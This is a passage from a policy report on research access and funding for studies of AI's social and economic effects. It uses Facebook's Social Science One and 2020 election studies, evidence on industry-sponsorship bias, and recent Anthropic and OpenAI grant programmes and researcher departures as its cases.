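The link weakened steadily with age. For workers over 40, employment grew slightly faster in occupations where people mostly worked with Claude. This is the best example so far of what researchers can learn by combining ADP's data on employment with Anthropic's data on AI use, since neither company has both.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues could match usage to employment only by occupation, though. They can see that employment of young programmers is falling and that people use Claude to automate programming, but not whether the firms that stopped hiring programmers were the ones that used Claude. Their main results also use a March 2025 edition of the Index to help explain changes that began in late 2022. They found a similar pattern for automation with later editions, but the results for collaborative use were mixed in a simpler comparison.

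Many researchers work at this level. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes several prominent studies that combine measures of AI exposure or use with employment by occupation. Anthropic has also tested a new measure of AI's effect on the labour market against early data, according to its *Economic Research* page.

A closer match would follow individual firms and, if possible, individual workers. It could work like this:

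1. Several developers report how much each business customer uses their products, for which kinds of task, and how much of the work it automates.
2. A statistical office, or another body that both sides trust, matches these figures to each firm's payroll or tax records and removes the names.
3. Researchers compare hiring, pay, employment and sales before and after a firm adopts AI with the same figures for similar firms that adopt it later.
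4. They follow workers who leave, to find out whether they get other jobs and what those jobs pay.

The sales figures help to distinguish the company that shrinks to 75 workers from the one that grows to 125. Following people who leave would show whether the six translators at the publisher found work elsewhere.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't has its own problems. A firm that buys AI early may already be growing faster than its competitors. Another may stop hiring because it expects AI to do the work next year, so AI affects its hiring before the firm starts using it. And if firms with AI take business from firms without it, the second group no longer shows what would have happened without AI.

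Developers could help with the first of these problems by offering a new product early, or at a discount, to firms chosen at random. Firms with and without the offer should then be otherwise similar. Only the developer can run that experiment, but it wouldn't need to see the payroll records or analyse the results.

The study would need more than one developer to take part, because a firm might use Claude for programming and Microsoft's Copilot for everything else. Business customers, which Anthropic left out of its pilot with Stanford, Oxford and METR, would also have to agree. They may be hard to persuade, because they have little to gain from research that might show they replaced their junior staff, so they would want a strong guarantee that nobody could identify them. The payroll company or tax authority would have to agree as well, and researchers independent of all these parties should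 decide what to publish.

Parts of this design already exist. The French researchers combined hiring records with a Banque de France survey of firms' AI use, so they could compare firms as well as occupations. Genre and Parpais describe a survey of this kind from early 2026, which questioned about 7,000 firms. Two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees said they used generative AI, mainly in support functions. But a manager answering a survey may not know how often staff use a chatbot or what they use it for, and developers' logs would be a much better source for that.

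Anthropic has linked its survey to individual people's use of Claude. It has their expectations about work, but no employment records to compare those expectations with. A cheap next step would be to ask the same 9,700 people, including those who have stopped using Claude, every few months whether they still have the same job.

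## What happened when Facebook worked with academics?

Facebook opened its data to academics in two large projects. The academics controlled what they published and the company controlled the data, and most of the problems came from the company's control of the data. The first project, Social Science One, began in 2018 and gave outside researchers a dataset to analyse for themselves. The second was a group of studies of the 2020 US election, which academics designed and Facebook's staff helped to run. AI companies that share usage data now face the same questions about privacy, money and trust. (Facebook's parent company renamed itself Meta in 2021.)

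### Social Science One

Gary King, a political scientist at Harvard, and Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, developed Social Science One within days of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which began when an academic broke Facebook's rules by selling users' data to a private company. *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships* (King and Persily, 2019) describes a standoff in which a company's employees and consultants can see its data but need permission to publish, while outside academics can publish freely but can't see the data.

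The solution was to split the academics into two groups. A commission of senior scholars could ask Facebook about any relevant data, system or policy. Members who saw confidential material agreed not to publish from it without the company's approval. The commission worked out which questions the data could answer and invited other academics to apply. Successful applicants got only the data for their projects, but could publish without Facebook's approval.

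If Facebook broke its promises, the commission had to tell the public, and it didn't need the company's permission. Eight foundations, including the Charles Koch Foundation and the Omidyar Network, jointly paid for the research. Facebook still had to agree to the general topic, it chose the first co-chairs with the foundations, and it could step in if a project threatened users' privacy, a current lawsuit or its own "competitive standing". That last ground is broad, because bad news about a product often helps its competitors.

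The academics had no way to make Facebook deliver the data on time. King and Persily, in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*, recalled that they had expected the work to take about two months, but it took twenty. The Social Science Research Council (2019), which managed the grants, announced in August that 83 scholars had received only part of the data they were expecting, and that some couldn't complete their research. The foundations recommended winding the project down if Facebook didn't deliver the rest by September 30.

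Facebook missed that deadline too. In December, the co-chairs and European advisers of Social Science One called the situation "untenable" and said the foundations had begun to withdraw. They also warned that every finding depended on trusting the platforms to supply complete and accurate data. They asked for independent auditors to verify that data.

Facebook finally released the data in February 2020, summarising how people had viewed, shared and reacted to 38 million web links. Disagreements over privacy law had caused much of the delay. Facebook sometimes argued that European data protection rules and its settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission prevented researchers from analysing data on individuals, even with names removed. King and Persily disagreed, but they acknowledged that Facebook had paid a $5 billion fine after Cambridge Analytica and would be the one to pay again if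 they were wrong.

The compromise was differential privacy, a set of methods that add random noise to figures so that nobody can identify a person from them. The noise made most estimates less certain and small groups hard to study. But Facebook kept its promise to let Social Science One choose the researchers, and it didn't ask to approve their papers.

### The missing half of the users

In September 2021, Facebook admitted that the American part of the dataset left out everyone whose political leanings the company couldn't detect, about half of its US users. *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (Alba, 2021) reported that academics had been using the data for two years. Facebook had given the flawed version to at least 110 researchers, according to *Identifying and addressing data asymmetries so as to enable (better) science*.

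One team quickly repeated its analysis on corrected data. *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data* had found that the dataset exaggerated the share of clicks going to fake news, because it included only links that people had shared publicly at least 100 times. In an addendum, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) reported that this share was 10% in the flawed data and 7% in the corrected data, compared with 2.5% in a representative sample, so their main conclusion held. The error had made Facebook look worse than it was, which makes deliberate manipulation less likely. It would have been a much bigger problem for a study of people with little interest in politics, since many of them were missing from the flawed data.

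The commission was supposed to vouch for the data and had the right to ask Facebook anything, but that wasn't enough to catch an error Facebook's own staff didn't know about. An auditor who compared the dataset with the company's internal totals might have noticed that it was missing data for half the country.

### The 2020 election studies

Much of what is known about the terms of the election studies comes from Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who was the project's independent observer. He watched more than 500 hours of meetings, did 41 interviews and had access to emails and drafts. He discussed the project with Hendrix in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (2023).

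King and Persily recommended Natalie Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University to lead the outside team. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts*, Stroud and Tucker then recruited fellow members of Social Science One. Wagner said critics could see these people as "pre-vetted by Meta", though some of them had criticised the company for years.

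Meta paid for the studies, but the outside academics took no money from it. They didn't get the raw data. CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook* explains that Meta employees ran the analyses on users' records. The 17 outside researchers could check the code and watch by screen share while Meta's staff tried different analyses.

Each paper's lead author was an outside academic, and the outside team had the final say on interpreting the results. Meta could refuse anything it thought would endanger privacy or break the law. It also refused to let the academics invent new features and test whether these reduced polarization. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) points out that every experimental design needed Meta's approval, so the academics were choosing among experiments the company would accept.

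The team registered its plans before analysing the data, which makes it harder to search through the results for a convenient one. But registration doesn't prevent later changes, and one paper disclosed about three dozen departures from its plan. Meta's executives weren't supposed to see the results until a few weeks before publication.

The first four papers came out on July 27, 2023. One of them, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), compared the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. Users given the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but after three months their political knowledge and polarization hadn't changed significantly. In another experiment, removing reshared posts from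 people's Facebook feeds reduced the political news they saw but had no detectable effect on their opinions.

Two later experiments were also large:

- One involved 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, some of whom deactivated their accounts for six weeks before the election. Leaving either platform reduced political participation, mostly online.
- The other involved 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, and removed political advertisements from some people's feeds for six weeks. It had no detectable effect on polarization or turnout.

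These results don't show that social media has little effect on politics. Three months is a short time if people become polarized over years, as they may, and Wagner thought an election campaign was probably the hardest time to reduce polarization. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* adds that people with the chronological feed often saw posts from friends who were still using the algorithm, so it could have influenced them indirectly.

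Bak-Coleman and colleagues also question the statistical threshold. Leaving Facebook appeared to reduce votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, with a p-value of 0.015, which would normally count as significant. After the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they had tested, the p-value rose to 0.076, which normally would not. The adjustment is good practice, because a study that tests many outcomes is likely to find some effects by chance. But Meta had used a threshold of 0.1 in earlier research on the benefits of its products for well-being. A company that uses a lenient threshold for benefits and a strict one for harms will make its products look better, even if it can defend each choice separately.

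### "Independence by permission"

Wagner concluded that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy but were not a model for future partnerships, because the academics had "independence by permission". He thought researchers should have some funding from outside the company, have access to the raw data, be able to learn how the platform works, and have influence over which work comes first.

The academics learned a great deal about how Meta worked, but they had to know what to ask. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but probably wouldn't volunteer anything more. The academics once asked for data on who followed whom, and Meta said no. After a journal had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that they could have used a different kind of network data, which another team on the project had. Wagner couldn't tell whether this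 was a misunderstanding or Meta had been holding back.

Meta also influenced the order of the papers. Its researchers expected the experiments on people's feeds to find the smallest effects, and recommended finishing them first. There was an innocent reason to do this, since experiments were quicker to analyse than studies that combined several kinds of data. Whatever the motive, the first headlines suggested that Facebook wasn't to blame for polarization.

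Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, said the studies added to evidence that the platforms alone didn't cause harmful polarization. Wagner replied that no serious researcher had claimed they did. The journal *Science* also objected to Clegg's interpretation. Stroud and Tucker had control over the papers but not over Meta's publicity. Meta had wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers came out, but held it back after they protested.

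Even the academics' refusal of Meta's money would be hard to copy elsewhere, because they could rely on their universities for research assistants and a public relations firm, which researchers in many countries couldn't afford.

### The dispute over the feed

The chronological-feed experiment ran from September 24 to December 23, 2020. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the ordinary feed, partly to reduce misinformation about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues didn't report these changes, so readers didn't know that the comparison feed had changed during the experiment.

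Most of the details are still secret. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, used a leaked congressional memo that he had helped to write to describe 12 of the changes. One measure reduced the number of people who saw posts that Facebook's software rated as likely to be hate speech or incitement. Another did the same for posts containing keywords associated with claims of voter fraud, until November 30. Facebook brought both measures back after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6.

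In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate how much the emergency changes had mattered. Guess and colleagues had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of Facebook news views that went to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after election day, and argued that the emergency changes could explain a considerable part of the difference between the feeds.

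The share of untrustworthy content was 41% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological feed. If the emergency changes reduced the algorithmic feed's share by 24% from November 3 until the experiment ended, it would have been only about 32% lower without them. This is a rough illustration, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and Meta withdrew some of the changes early.

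According to Jackson, Guess and colleagues stood by their process and results, and pointed out that they had always described the findings as more nuanced than Meta suggested. Heiss and Freiling (2026) report in *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* that Guess and colleagues also accepted that the changes could have affected the results. The original paper had warned that a different ranking system might give different results, but that warning didn't tell readers that Meta had altered the system during the experiment.

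Bagchi and colleagues measured what people saw, so they didn't disprove the finding that the chronological feed left polarization unchanged. But if the emergency measures made the ordinary feed less inflammatory, switching to a chronological feed might have had a different effect at another time.

They could raise the problem because they had the Social Science One dataset and didn't need Meta to review their work on it. The earlier project, despite its faults, had let outsiders check the later one. By 2024, Meta hadn't updated the dataset for two years and had no similar partnership to study that year's election.

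### Which safeguards worked

The table compares the safeguards in Facebook's two projects with those in Anthropic's pilot and in OpenAI's trial with MIT.

| Safeguard | Facebook's projects | AI partnerships |
|---|---|---|
| Academics decide what to publish | Worked in both | Anthropic kept this, but can review drafts |
| Money from outside the company | Foundations paid at first, then began to withdraw; Meta paid for the election studies | Anthropic paid to run its pilot |
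| Outsiders choose the researchers | Worked, though the election team came from a small network | Anthropic chose groups it already knew |
| Plans registered in advance | Restrained the academics, but not Meta | OpenAI and MIT did this for their trial |
| Outside check that data are complete | Missing | Anthropic's outside audit tested only privacy |
| Independent observer | Worked | No known equivalent |
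| Record of product changes | Missing | No known requirement |

Meta has since become stricter about what researchers can see. In a newer project with the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes transparent research, it is giving four selected laboratories data about teenage users. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say the laboratories can't request the specific content those teenagers saw, although Meta's internal research had linked some harms to particular kinds of content. Journals will review the study plans in advance and guarantee publication whatever the results, but without data on that content the laboratories can't test those links.

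A record of product changes would be especially useful for research on AI, because developers often change their models and the hidden instructions that guide them. If a chatbot becomes warmer in May, a researcher comparing April's conversations with June's might wrongly conclude that its users had become lonelier. A developer could prevent this mistake by giving researchers a dated list of changes, in confidence if necessary.

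## What happens when AI companies pay for outside research?

When AI companies pay for outside research, more research gets done, but the companies gain a say in which questions researchers study and who can afford to study them. In medicine, industry-sponsored studies favour the sponsor's product more often than other studies do. The academics who led Meta's election studies avoided this problem by refusing the company's money. Few researchers work at a university that can cover the costs of such research, and Anthropic and OpenAI now offer outsiders large sums.

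### What the companies fund

Anthropic began with small grants. In June 2025 it offered academics between $10,000 and $50,000 to study AI's effects on the economy, plus $5,000 of credit for using Claude, according to SiliconANGLE's *New Anthropic initiative will fund research into the economic impact of AI* (2025). Albergotti's *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact* (2025) reports that the programme, Economic Futures, followed Dario Amodei's predictions of a steep rise in unemployment. Anthropic aimed the awards at economists, data scientists and PhD students, and asked them to share their findings within six months. It has since stopped taking applications.

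A year later, Anthropic was offering far more. On June 10, Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact*, reported that the company would pay for trials and evaluations of public policies it considered promising. In Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026), published in July, the company listed five priorities:

- how employers introduce AI and what this does to their workers;
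- retraining and other help for people who have to change jobs;
- income support for people who lose work to AI;
- ways to give workers a financial stake in the growth AI brings;
- public spending, such as guaranteed jobs or more staff for schools and libraries.

Anthropic expects most grants to be between $5 million and $30 million. At those sizes, the fund would pay for between 7 and 40 projects. Anthropic won't directly fund anything below $1 million. Universities, research institutes and nonprofits that have run large field experiments can apply. Anthropic wants grantees to publish what they are learning at key milestones, because a late answer may be useless. It doesn't say in the agenda who will choose the projects or whether it can review findings before publication.

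Some of the research Anthropic invites could cost it money, such as studies of taxes on computing power and automation, and experiments that compare AI systems designed with workers against systems that managers impose on them. But the priorities all concern how society should adapt to AI, not whether developers should release it more slowly, although Anthropic raises a similar question in its own institute's agenda. Researchers can propose other subjects, but they have a better chance of funding if they keep to the listed priorities.

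In August 2026, Anthropic offered another $5 million for tests of how AI affects users' wellbeing. Grantees get model access and technical help, work independently, and must publish their tests in a form any developer can use. In *Apply Now*, Vota (2026) reported that most grants would be between $500,000 and $1.5 million, that Anthropic would not veto or delay findings, and that grantees had to disclose the funding. Researchers should want these terms in any company grant.

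Even with such terms, a funder can influence the method. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* asks for tests that count both harmful answers and refusals of requests the model should have met. It suggests at least 100 different scenarios for long conversations and 1,000 for single exchanges. This is good advice for a benchmark, but it would not suit a psychologist's year-long interview study of twenty families. Anthropic also warns against letting a model grade "itself or its relatives", though it used this method to estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI R&D.

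OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange gives the lead researchers on each project $25,000, plus $7,500 a month for an assistant, so a ten-month project would receive $100,000. In its request for proposals, OpenAI (2026) offered access to approved usage data under a confidentiality agreement, and said it would judge applications partly on their relevance to its own team's priorities. Researchers control the design and analysis, but have to coordinate publication through an "agreed OpenAI review path". OpenAI says the review will ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context", a phrase vague enough that the company could use it to dispute almost any unwelcome figure.

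OpenAI also funds policy research. *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants to 14 projects, chosen from more than 400 responses. They share $1 million, an average of about $71,000 each, and up to another $1 million in credits. The recipients include the Tax Foundation, which will study how to tax an economy with more AI, and Yonsei University, which will test whether AI can help assess how well South Korea's parliament oversees the government. The call for applications, *Industrial Policy Grants* (2026), required each applicant to name a proposal from OpenAI's policy paper to "develop, evaluate, or challenge", so applicants could disagree with OpenAI but only on a subject it had set.

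OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) describes an earlier programme in which a panel of internal researchers and experts chose the winners. OpenAI wanted results that could inform its own safety work and the wider field. It received more than 1,000 applications for up to $2 million in grants. OpenAI's NextGenAI programme, which SiliconANGLE also described, provides $50 million of funding, computing and credits to academics at 15 research institutions.

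The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend more than any of these programmes. In *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* (May 2026), Siddarth and Zaremba announced an initial $250 million for measuring AI's economic effects, helping workers through the change, and finding new ways to share the gains. The money will fund outside grants and the Foundation's own work. But the Foundation controls OpenAI and owns a large stake in it, so its money isn't independent of the company.

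Google's nearest equivalent is the Digital Futures Project, which it launched earlier, in September 2023, with a $20 million fund for think tanks and universities studying AI. The Brookings Institution and a group at MIT that studies the future of work were among the first recipients.

### Who the $1 million minimum shuts out

Anthropic's new fund won't consider individuals applying in a personal capacity, so most of the people the company's first grants were meant for can't apply on their own. A PhD student with an idea for a $40,000 study would have to join a proposal at least 25 times as large, submitted by a university or institute. The fund accepts nonprofits that have run large field experiments, but few unions, children's charities or digital rights groups have done so. Applicants can be from any country, but a small university in a poor country will rarely have the staff to manage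 a $5 million trial.

The minimum also excludes useful kinds of research. One of Bo and colleagues' interviewees had to abandon a $300,000 study of how people work with AI. That study would have been too small to qualify, as would most interview studies and most attempts to check someone else's analysis. When Facebook corrected its flawed dataset, one team quickly reran its old analysis and showed how much the error mattered. A fund that pays only for large new trials won't support inexpensive work like that.

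Anthropic set the minimum because it found many small grants hard to manage, and $200 million would pay for 4,000 grants of $50,000. But it says only that it won't fund smaller projects "directly", so a university or foundation could perhaps take one large grant and divide it up. This would also put some distance between Anthropic and the researchers.

Other programmes fill only part of the gap. OpenAI's policy grants are the right size for a modest study, but they went to about one in thirty of those who responded. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes $40.5 million of unrestricted grants to 208 American community organisations, averaging about $195,000 each. Those groups can spend the money on research, but the Foundation gave it for community work and wider use of AI.

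### Does company money affect the findings?

The best evidence comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) is a review for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical research. It combined the results of 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had no industry sponsor. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would.

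The review couldn't establish whether sponsored studies also understated harm. They reported favourable results on side effects 1.37 times as often as other studies, but the confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so the difference could go in either direction.

Poor methods didn't explain the pattern. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks, and better on blinding (keeping people in a trial from knowing who is getting the treatment). But their conclusions agreed with their own results less often. Lundh and colleagues concluded that there was an industry bias that the standard checks miss. For example, a company can compare its drug with a weak rival or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. But companies may also sponsor trials mainly of drugs that are likely to work, which would produce the same pattern without any bias. The review can't fully separate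 these explanations.

In their earlier paper on the risks of industry influence, Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite similar results for tobacco and sugar. Scientists with tobacco funding were less likely to find a link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer, and reviewers with soda industry funding were much more likely to conclude that the link between sugar and obesity was unclear.

The closest equivalent in AI to a drug company funding a trial of its own drug would be an AI company paying someone to test its own chatbot. A trial of income support is less like a drug trial, because Anthropic doesn't sell income support. But Anthropic still has an interest in the result, since a cheap remedy for job losses would make its products easier to defend.

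Research on social media is closer to AI, but its evidence is less direct. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They looked for authors who had worked for, taken money from or collaborated with employees of Meta, X, Google or Microsoft within the last three to five years, depending on the journal's rules. They found such ties for 49% of the papers, but only 20% of the papers disclosed any. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had ties.

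The 49% isn't the share of research that companies paid for. A collaboration counted even if no money changed hands, and a Google grant counted against a paper about Twitter. On the other hand, the true number of ties is probably higher. When the team checked the CVs of academics who had edited the papers, public records showed only 14% of the years in which those editors had received company funding. (Two of the team's four members belong to a research centre that has received money from Microsoft, which they disclosed.)

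Besides widespread failure to disclose industry ties, the study found that researchers with such ties were overrepresented in work on why people share misinformation and underrepresented in work on how the platforms themselves behave. This would suit a company that wanted to blame users instead of its product. But the team couldn't tell whether companies had changed researchers' interests or had supported people whose interests already suited the companies. It also didn't test whether papers with ties reached more favourable conclusions.

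*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch et al., 2025) covers 49,811 papers published from 1998 to 2022 at ten leading AI conferences. The researchers identified funders mainly from the acknowledgements. The share of papers with industry funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. From 2018 to 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funders and 2% of papers with none. Industry-funded papers also tended to cite one another and to favour recent work.

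This is also an association, and it concerns the attention papers get rather than their conclusions. Companies may choose researchers who are already well known, or provide computing power that leads to more impressive results. If technology researchers disclose as little as the social media study suggests, acknowledgements are also an unreliable record of funding, and some papers in the unfunded group may have had company money. The research still lacks a study that compares how researchers with and without company funding answer the same question about AI's effects, such as whether chatbots make people lonelier.

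### How research can tilt without misconduct

Suppose ten honest teams study whether heavy chatbot use makes people lonelier. Five run month-long trials, which tend to find small harms because a month is a short time for friendships to fade. The other five follow people for years and tend to find larger harms. A company funds the first five, perhaps because their results come sooner. With the extra money, each of those teams publishes two papers, while each of the others publishes one. Ten of the fifteen papers now come from month-long trials, so most of the published research points to small harms.

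Anyone who averages the results will get a different answer, even though nobody has invented or hidden anything and each paper would pass a careful check. If loneliness rises by 1 point on some scale in the short trials and by 3 in the longer studies, the average increase falls from 2 points to about 1.7.

The effect can grow. Suppose each of five funded teams trains someone who starts another team with the same method, and the company funds the new teams too. There are then ten funded teams and still five others.

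| Stage | Papers finding small harms | Papers finding larger harms | Share finding small harms | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No company money | 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.0 |
| First round of grants | 10 | 5 | 67% | 1.7 |
| After the funded teams double | 20 | 5 | 80% | 1.4 |

Philosophers of science call this process industrial selection. Bak-Coleman and colleagues explain that funding leads to publications and publications lead to promotion, so the researchers a company supports may later decide whom to hire or which papers to accept. The social media study found that a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of all industry support, measured in years, and that academic editors were more likely than authors in general to have industry ties. Companies can also build ties with academics by offering them jobs.

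A company can skew a field by funding research on subjects other than the possible harms of its product. Coca-Cola paid for research on how inactivity leads to obesity. Inactivity does contribute to obesity, but the research drew attention away from sugar. An AI company could similarly fund excellent work on teaching teenagers to use chatbots sensibly, but none on whether it had designed its chatbot to keep them talking.

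It is harder to predict which way AI companies would bias research on jobs. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has warned of large job losses. A study that found very small effects would undermine those warnings and might disappoint investors who expect AI to do a great deal of paid work. Anthropic could therefore have reason to favour researchers who expect major disruption, while a company worried about regulation might prefer researchers who don't.

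Disclosure helps readers notice the tilt. In the example, they could separate the funded papers from the others and see that one group reports 1 point and the other reports 3. But they shouldn't assume that money changed anyone's answer, since the funded teams would have found the same thing without it. It would be more useful to ask why short trials and long studies disagree. Bak-Coleman and colleagues add that disclosure lets other funders look for independent researchers to support. If a foundation paid for one more paper from each of the five neglected teams, the first round would end with ten papers on each side.

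### Would the research happen without company money?

The main argument for accepting the money is that much of the research wouldn't happen without it. OpenAI's mental health grants drew many applications, which suggests that many researchers are short of money. Some of the trials Anthropic wants to fund are very expensive. Giving 1,000 people $1,500 a month for three years would cost $54 million, not including the researchers' pay. A university can't cover that from its own budget, and a government may not want to spend it on job losses that haven't happened yet.

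There is also a case for making companies pay. If they profit from a technology that may put people out of work, taxpayers shouldn't have to bear the whole cost of finding out what to do about it. Anthropic can afford to contribute, since its reported annualised revenue for July works out to $200 million in a little over a day.

This is a good argument for company funding, but not for letting the company choose the projects or review the results. It is also much stronger for large trials than for cheap studies. Researchers who need only a few thousand dollars and some public data can often find them elsewhere, and they should try to if they are studying a company's own product.

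### Keeping the money at arm's length

Under arm's-length funding, a company pays but another body decides who gets the money. The best-known example is the Health Effects Institute in Boston, set up in 1980 to study air pollution from vehicles. Its core funding has come in roughly equal parts from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. A committee of scientists, rather than the sponsors, selects and oversees the studies. A separate committee reviews the results, and the institute publishes them whether or not they suit the sponsors.

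The institute's independence was tested in the late 1990s. A Harvard study had found that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted of six American cities than in the least polluted, and the government relied partly on the study to set limits on fine particles. Industry groups disputed the findings and demanded the data. Harvard gave the data to the institute, which had an outside team reanalyse them. The motor industry had paid for much of the institute's work and had an interest in a weaker result, but in 2000 the team reported nearly the same result as the original study.

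The reanalysis took about three years, which would be too slow for many questions about AI. The arrangement also needs a government willing to pay its share without interfering. But AI companies could copy the practice of having separate groups pay for studies, choose them and review them.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million from those companies and several philanthropists. The Meridian Institute, an independent nonprofit, ran the fund until Meridian closed in 2025, and the Forum now manages the grants itself. Pooling the money still makes it harder for one company to steer grants to researchers it favors, but it offers less protection when all the companies share an interest. The philanthropic money isn't entirely separate from the companies either, since one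 of the donors, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs a grant competition called the Alignment Project. It launched the project in July 2025 with £15 million from public, private and philanthropic partners, including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, and offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million. By February 2026, the total had reached £27 million and the institute had chosen its first 60 projects. OpenAI had contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth, so the project could probably survive if OpenAI left. The project is too new to have faced anything like the dispute over air pollution, and the research it funds, on how to make AI systems behave as intended, is less awkward for a company than research on whether its product harms children.

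Anthropic could afford to set up something larger. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. Its board can add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The fund could make large donations to nonprofits, and Anthropic gives the labour market as an example of a problem it might address. But the fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so its money isn't independent of Anthropic. Anthropic could make the funding for research independent by giving some of the shares to a separate body, with trustees it doesn't appoint and no right to take the money back.

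Foundations can fund research without company money. In October 2025, ten of them, including Ford and MacArthur, launched Humanity AI, which plans to spend $500 million over five years on making AI serve the public. That is more than Anthropic's research fund, though only part of the $500 million will pay for research. Foundations also have their own preferences, and it is hard to find one that is completely separate from the technology industry. Mozilla, another of the ten, gets much of its income from a search agreement with Google.

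Foundation money is especially useful for small studies, repeat analyses and subjects that companies would rather avoid. But it can't buy access to usage data. Eight foundations paid for Social Science One so that its researchers wouldn't depend on Facebook's money, but Facebook still delivered the data more than a year late.

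## Can a company's own researchers publish unwelcome findings?

Researchers at AI companies can publish unwelcome findings only if their employer allows it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released results that reflect badly on AI products. But neither appears to have promised its staff the right to publish over management's objections, and former OpenAI employees have said that publishing there became difficult. Staff researchers depend on one company for their salary, their data and permission to publish, while an academic with a company grant usually has a university's support as well.

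### Where a company can shape a study

Suppose an economist at an AI company suspects that businesses using its coding agent hire fewer graduates. The first obstacle may be a manager who would rather have a study of how much time the agent saves. The economist also needs access to customer records, which the legal department can refuse. Someone then has to approve the paper. Even after approval, executives can delay it until they have a remedy to announce, or until the company has sold its shares. They can also publish it quietly and promote the study of time savings instead.

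Some of this control is reasonable. A company has to protect its customers' privacy, and colleagues who review a draft may find real mistakes. But those reviewers may look much harder for mistakes in a result they dislike.

If a company blocks a paper, outsiders may find out because the author resigns or talks to a journalist. They are least likely to notice the company's influence over which questions its researchers choose, since a study that nobody dared to propose leaves no trace.

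### The departures from OpenAI's economics team

In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more "guarded" about publishing research on the economic harm AI might do. According to Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, four unnamed sources told WIRED that frustration over this had led at least two members of the economic research team to quit, including Tom Cunningham, who left in September. An unnamed economist who had worked with OpenAI alleged that the company was increasingly publishing work that glorified its own technology.

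Cunningham explained himself in a parting message to colleagues. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". In Landymore's harsher paraphrase, Cunningham said the team was already acting as a propaganda arm. Many company researchers would probably admit to the tension, but in Landymore's version Cunningham accuses the team of having given in to it.

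Soon afterwards, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued in a Slack message to staff that the company should "build solutions" as well as publish research on "hard subjects". OpenAI puts AI into the world, he wrote, so "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". Kwon didn't tell anyone to withhold a result. But if researchers had to offer a solution with every problem, they would be slowest to publish the problems that nobody knew how to solve.

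OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, told WIRED that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Ronnie Chatterji as chief economist, and that the team's work covered disruption as well as benefits.

The evidence for these claims varies. WIRED saw Kwon's message but relied on sources for its description of Cunningham's. OpenAI made its denial on the record. The central accusation, that OpenAI held back negative findings, comes from anonymous sources, and neither eWeek nor Landymore identifies a paper that the company blocked. Managers may have rejected finished work, or they may have discouraged certain projects before they produced a paper.

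Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, left in October 2024. He wrote publicly that the company had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on every subject that mattered to him. His complaint is about heavy review, which could also delay welcome findings.

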